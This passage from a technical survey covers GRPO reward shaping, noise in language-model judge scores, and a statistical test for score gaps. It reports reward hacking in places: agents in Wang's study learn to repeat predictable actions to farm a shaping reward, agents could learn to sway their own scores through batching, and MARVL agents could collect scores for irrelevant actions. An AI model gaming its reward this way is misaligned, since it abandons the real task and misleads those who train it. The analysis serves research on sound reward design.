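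*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, the division keeps only the sign of the difference. If one run goes each way, the better run gets +1 and the other −1, whatever the margin. Right wins 80% of these comparisons, so GRPO trains the agent to go right. If the agent tries both routes equally often, the same reversal occurs in groups of four and eight but not in groups of 32. This agrees with *SocialRL* (2026), which proves that GRPO's update approaches the ordinary policy-gradient direction as the group size G grows, with a correction that shrinks as 1/G.

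If all task rewards in a group are equal, as when every run fails, dividing by the group's standard deviation scales even tiny shaping noise up to a standard deviation of 1, as it did with the artificial noise in *ReDit*. For example, leftover shaping totals of 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 become values between −1.34 and +1.34. Bay and Yearick calculated that, on a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, 44% of groups of eight would be all correct or all incorrect.

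*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) shows how much damage this can do. Language-model agents learned text-based household tasks with a reward of 10 for success. At each step, they also predicted their next observation, and the shaping reward was 0.1 times the change in prediction accuracy. The intermediate accuracies cancel over a whole run, so shaping could add or subtract at most 0.1 in total. But this GRPO program pooled the rewards of individual steps before dividing, so the cancellation did not prevent the damage.

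| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GRPO without shaping | 49.5% |
| GRPO with shaping | 1.0% |
| GRPO with shaping, coefficient cut to a tenth | 1.0% |
| No division, with shaping | 51.6% |
| No division, without shaping | 52.6% |
| GRPO with random potentials | 23.4% |

The agents that failed had learned to repeat actions with predictable results. Because this potential depends on the agent's own predictions, the 1999 theorem does not cover it. Even so, the fourth row shows that the shaping did little harm once the division was removed.

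The potentials in the last row are closer to noisy language-model scores. They were random, with the same variance per step, and the agent could not influence them. Success still fell by 26 points, although it did not collapse. This is a single run, and Wang did not test random potentials without the division, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the loss the division caused.

**Noisy task rewards.** Other recent work studies noise in the task reward instead of in a potential. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division by the standard deviation improved both the quality and the variety of answers when a reward model gave dense, noisy scores. Removing it made little difference in mathematics with exact right-or-wrong rewards. *Rate or Fate?* analyses a judge that sometimes rejects right answers. With perfect grading,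 the share of wrong answers eventually falls as 1/t² over t training steps, because the standard deviation shrinks as nearly all the group's answers become right, and dividing by it enlarges the updates. Wrong rejections keep the standard deviation above zero, so the share falls only as 1/t.

The effect of an error also depends on whether the whole group shares it. In one study covered by *Checking the Checkers*, flipping every reward in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of clean training, while flipping 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A program that shapes GRPO rewards should therefore give all runs in a group the same score for their common starting state. Subtracting the group average then removes that score exactly. Drawing a separate score for each run would add differences that dividing by the group's standard deviation could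 enlarge.

Another option is to correct the rewards when the error rates are known. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates how often a judge marks right answers wrong and wrong answers right, then adjusts the update to compensate. This raised accuracy by up to 6.7 points in mathematics and 1.5 in programming. However, the method requires errors to follow the estimated rates, and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* found no significant improvement from such corrections when the errors depended on the question.

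Dropping the division also has drawbacks. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that dividing by each question's standard deviation adapts the step size to that question and speeds up learning while questions differ widely in difficulty. In *GDPO* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model was trained to call software tools with one reward for correctness and another for format. With GRPO, 76% of its outputs had the correct format, but without the division none did. When the two rewards were normalised separately, 81% did. Wang also normalised the shaping reward separately and capped its contribution at 0.1. This prevented the collapse, but in a final evaluation the two trained agents succeeded in 28% and 32% of 140 tasks, compared with 43% and 41% for the matching agents without shaping.

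## Measured noise in language-model scores and how to test a scorer

The examples so far mostly assumed that a model's scores for a state have a standard deviation of σ = 0.1. Studies from 2025 and 2026 measured this variation by having models score the same items repeatedly. Most had models grade text, such as essays or chatbot answers, and only a few used states that an agent might be in.

### How much repeated scores vary

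In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two OpenAI models rate pairs of answers to 29 questions on a 1-to-10 scale, with 50 ratings per answer at temperature 1. Ratings of the same answer had a standard deviation of 0.60 points, or 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese-language essays three times each at temperature 0.7. Repeated grades of the same essay had a standard deviation of 43 points out of 1,000, or 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale.

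Both figures are below 0.1, but scores for an agent's states could be noisier, because a potential also has to cover hopeless and half-finished states. The answers in Yagubyan's test averaged more than 9 out of 10, and scores that close to the limit have little room to vary. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), which used 12 judge models and 5,000 prompts, also found that ratings bunch near the top of the scale.

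Judges that choose between labels can be very inconsistent. Haldar and Hockenmaier (*Rating Roulette*, 2025) ran three open-weight models three times on the same items and measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. When the models judged whether a summary was consistent with its article, alpha ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 to 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they compared two chatbot conversations, it ranged from 0.27 to 0.56, and even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

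Variation of this kind does not break the equal-means condition if arrivals and departures use the same prompt and settings.

### Why scores still vary at temperature zero

Lowering the temperature removes much of the noise. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports five scores for each of 30 items at three temperatures. The average standard deviation fell from 1.01 at temperature 1 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.07 at 0. Sunkavalli attributes between 38% and 100% of the variance between repeats to the sampling temperature, depending on the model.

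How much noise remains at temperature zero depends on the model. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, had four models compare pairs of answers ten times at that temperature through one cloud service. Two runs disagreed on 0.13% of comparisons for Claude Haiku 4.5 in one test and on 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in another. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rated single answers from 1 to 10, the standard deviation was 0.11 points, or about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) also found Haiku 4.5 very steady, with 94% of its scores identical over three runs.

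Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the remaining variation to how servers process requests. Computers round sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result. A server handles several users' requests in one batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. The result for one user therefore depends on how busy the server is.

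Tiny differences can change the output when two words are almost equally likely to come next. The company asked a large Qwen model for 1,000 answers about the physicist Richard Feynman at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens (words or parts of words). Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". With software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the best version of this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

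*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the graphics processors also affect the output. It also found that reasoning models vary most, because an early difference changes the rest of the output. A scorer that outputs only a number should therefore vary less than one that first writes out its reasoning.

An agent cannot foresee other users' traffic, so it can't exploit this noise. The average arrival and departure scores also stay equal if both kinds of call run under the same mix of server loads. The averages might differ if a designer runs the model privately and scores arrivals in large batches but departures one at a time. The same prompt in the same batch then gives the same result each time, so a rounding difference between arrival and departure scores would recur instead of averaging out.

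Setting the temperature to zero can also change the average score. *GYROval* (2026) cites a true-or-false test in which switching from temperature 1 to zero moved the expected value from 2/3 to 3/4. The same happens with the yes-or-no judge from the two-route example. If it answers yes 30% of the time on the left and 80% on the right at temperature 1, then at temperature zero it always answers no on the left and yes on the right. If a program scores arrivals at temperature zero and departures at temperature 1, the average gap is −0.3 on the left and +0.2 on the right. The shaped returns are then 0.43 and 0.79, so the agent goes right.

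Sampling may give better scores. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's summary test, Qwen 3 matched human labels 79.2% of the time without sampling, 79.4% in an average run with sampling and 80.6% with a majority vote over three runs. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), which trains models to write weather reports, uses temperature zero but scores each report three times and takes the mean.

### Some items vary much more than others

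Averages hide that models are consistent on most items and inconsistent on a minority. In Ayyagari's main test, Gemini's verdict changed at least once in ten runs on only 12.5% of comparisons. On those comparisons, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time. In Yagubyan's test, verdicts differed from the majority verdict 2.9% of the time on average for 14 of the 29 questions, and 23.6% of the time for the other 15.

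Noise also depends on the criterion being scored. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that two of their models rated summaries consistently for coherence but not for fluency, so two prompts that both ask for a number from 1 to 5 can produce very different amounts of noise.

These findings are relevant to whether scores have equal variance across states, which matters for risk-averse agents and for algorithms that take a maximum. A designer can make the variances more equal by averaging more answers for the states whose scores vary most. This leaves a state's mean score unchanged if the program sets the number of answers before reading them.

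### What moves the average score

Context in the prompt threatens the equal-means condition more than random variation does. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models rate 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. One version of the prompt included a note that presented the text as a revised attempt and gave it an earlier score, drawn at random between 0 and 3.99. The note clearly lowered the average ratings of seven models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1 by 0.41. On a scale from 0 to 1, these shifts are 0.14 and 0.08.

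A program would create a similar situation if it showed the model a state's arrival score when asking for its departure score. If this lowered departure scores by 0.08, every visit would have a gap of +0.08, about eight times the gap at which delay becomes advantageous in the looping example. The effect could be smaller in practice, because the earlier scores in the experiment were always below the pass mark and were unrelated to the text.

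In the models that Kapetanovic and colleagues examined more closely, the presence of the note affected scores much more than the number in it, so the main effect was a shift in the average. Merely pulling the second score towards the first would be harmless, since a state's two scores may depend on each other. The average shift was about as large at temperature 0 as at temperature 2. In a test on one model and task, neither a warning to disregard the note nor a request to reason step by step reduced it.

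Other items in the same prompt can have a similar effect. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had five open-weight models grade 2,000 items per task in batches of 25. Putting the items into different random batches changed 11–22% of decisions about harmful comments and short exam answers, but only 2.9–3.9% of decisions about star ratings. Both the other texts in the batch and the models' own earlier verdicts influenced the decisions.

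If a program scores arrivals and departures in the same kind of random batch, the batch's influence adds noise with the same average for both. Scoring arrivals alongside other candidate states but departures alone is riskier, because batching shifts verdicts in a way that repetition doesn't remove. Xie and Alanwar compared single-item grading with the majority verdict from 15 random batches, and the two still differed on 8.4–17.8% of the harm and exam decisions. An agent that can affect which states share a prompt might also learn to influence its own scores.

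These percentages would exaggerate the effect on a numerical score. Xie and Alanwar calculate that if half of all decisions are positive, a context change that accounts for 1% of the variance in the underlying scores flips 4.5% of decisions. A potential built from numerical scores would change much less than one built from yes-or-no answers.

Scores also depend on the prompt's wording and the model version. In Yagubyan's test, a reworded prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that scores shift with the order of the rubric, the labels for the score levels and any reference answer in the prompt. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models and found that the average essay score differed within each pair by 19 to 133 points out of 1,000. These shifts cancel if they apply to both uses of a state's score.

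### Evidence from agents' states

In *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026), vision-language models rated the progress of recorded robot runs from 1 to 5. Rewording the task instruction while keeping the images the same varied the ratings substantially more than repeating the same call did. A program that words the task differently on arrival and departure could therefore give the two scores different means in every state. The order bias that Müller and Kudenko measured on robot images is a similar risk for prompts that show two states.

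The number of score levels affects how consistently a model rates. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a model rated stages of expert robot runs ten times at temperature zero. On a drawer-opening task, three levels gave fairly consistent ratings that rose with progress, while two or four gave less consistent ones. With two levels, the model sometimes rated the completed task as bad. If the ratings are used as a potential, such errors leave the optimal policy unchanged as long as they are equally common when the agent enters a state and when it leaves.

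The same holds for the errors in *MARVL* (2026), where actions irrelevant to a robot's task often receive small but consistently positive scores. To stop the agent from collecting these scores instead of doing the task, *MARVL* filters them with a threshold based on scores from the first 10,000 steps.

*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration* (2026) measures how much accuracy varies between runs. GPT-5.5 judged the same 120 clips from a robot's viewpoint three times on each of two tasks, and its accuracy had standard deviations of 2.9 and 1.0 percentage points. Overall accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change, so these figures are weak evidence of how noisy any one state's score is.

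None of these studies compares a state's scores under arrival and departure prompts, so a designer who uses fresh draws has to measure the difference on their own system.

### A test for score gaps

The test uses visits to intermediate states from the agent's own runs:

1. Save a sample of visits from early and late in training. For each, record the state, the actions before and after it, the length of the run, everything the agent saw, and the scores the program used.
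2. Rebuild the exact arrival and departure prompts and score both, with the same model settings, batch sizes and error handling as in training.
3. Subtract each departure score from its arrival score and average the gaps.
4. Compare the average gaps of different states, actions and run lengths.
5. Check whether anything the agent saw before entering a state predicts the gap there.

The fourth step matters because opposite gaps can cancel in the overall average. In the two-route example, suppose the average gap is +0.06 on the right and −0.06 on the left. If the agent visits each equally often, the overall average is zero, but the gap is still 0.12 higher on the right, which is enough to make the agent go right. Comparing gaps across actions can reveal a departure prompt that mentions the agent's next move, and comparing them across run lengths can reveal gaps that reward delay.

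With many groups, some will look suspicious by chance. Among 100 groups with no true gap, about five will have an average more than two standard errors from zero. A threshold of 3.5 standard errors keeps the chance of any false alarm near 5%.

For the fifth step, the designer can fit a prediction model to half of the runs and test it on the other half. The model's inputs should include whatever the agent could have used, such as earlier scores, the step number or the age of the prompt's examples. The designer should repeat this step and the averages with the scores recorded during training, because some problems may not appear in new draws. For example, the gaps caused by a planner that reuses its own ratings appear only in the recorded scores.

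If the agent is risk-sensitive, the scorer should also be tested for equal variance, which requires at least two answers to the same prompt. If the noise is normally distributed, 200 such pairs from each group of states are enough to estimate a standard deviation of 0.1 to within about 0.005. This is precise enough to detect the 0.04 difference between the two states, which reversed the choice of route under CVaR.

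### How many visits the test needs

If each score has a standard deviation of σ and the draws are independent, a gap has a standard deviation of σ√2. The average over n visits then has a standard error of σ√(2/n). At σ = 0.1, a standard error of 0.005 takes

n = 2 × 0.1² / 0.005² = 800 visits.

Two standard errors are then 0.01, about the size of the gap that makes delay worthwhile in the looping example. The prediction step needs a similar number of visits. If the predictable part of the gap has a standard deviation of 0.01, its correlation with the measured gap is 0.07, which equals two standard errors at 800 test visits.

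Large gaps take far fewer samples to detect. A shift of 0.08, like GPT-4.1's in the anchoring experiment, is more than five standard errors with 100 visits. Sunkavalli found that scoring 20 essays with both an old and a new model was usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, while the smallest change needed about 100 essays.

Guaranteeing a small loss of true return takes far more visits. The next table gives the average gap that limits the loss to 0.1 under the earlier bound, and the number of visits at which two standard errors equal that gap, with σ = 0.1.

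| Discount γ | Largest allowed average gap | Visits for one overall average | Visits for 100 groups of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.0056 | 2,600 | 260,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.0005 | 320,000 | 32 million |
| 0.999 | 0.00005 | 32 million | 3.2 billion |

The test can need even more visits, because these numbers are for a measured average of exactly zero. If the average is one standard error from zero, as is common, the test at γ = 0.99 needs 720,000 visits. The bound also applies to each state, so one overall average is not enough, and a group average is enough only if the states in the group have similar gaps.

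The number of visits needed depends strongly on the scorer. It falls from 320,000 to about 140,000 with the noise that Yagubyan measured, and rises to 6.7 million with a yes-or-no judge that answers yes 30% of the time. If the program reads probabilities from the model's internals instead of sampling answers, the designer mainly needs enough visits to cover the different kinds of state.

Each visit in the test takes two model calls, so one overall average at γ = 0.99 takes 640,000 calls. If the program instead stored the arrival score and reused it on departure, the same number of calls would score 640,000 visits during training, each with a gap of exactly zero.

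A program with stored scores still needs a check for coding errors, but the check requires no extra model calls. On every visit, the program can compare the number it added on arrival with the number it subtracts on departure, and a single mismatch reveals a mistake.
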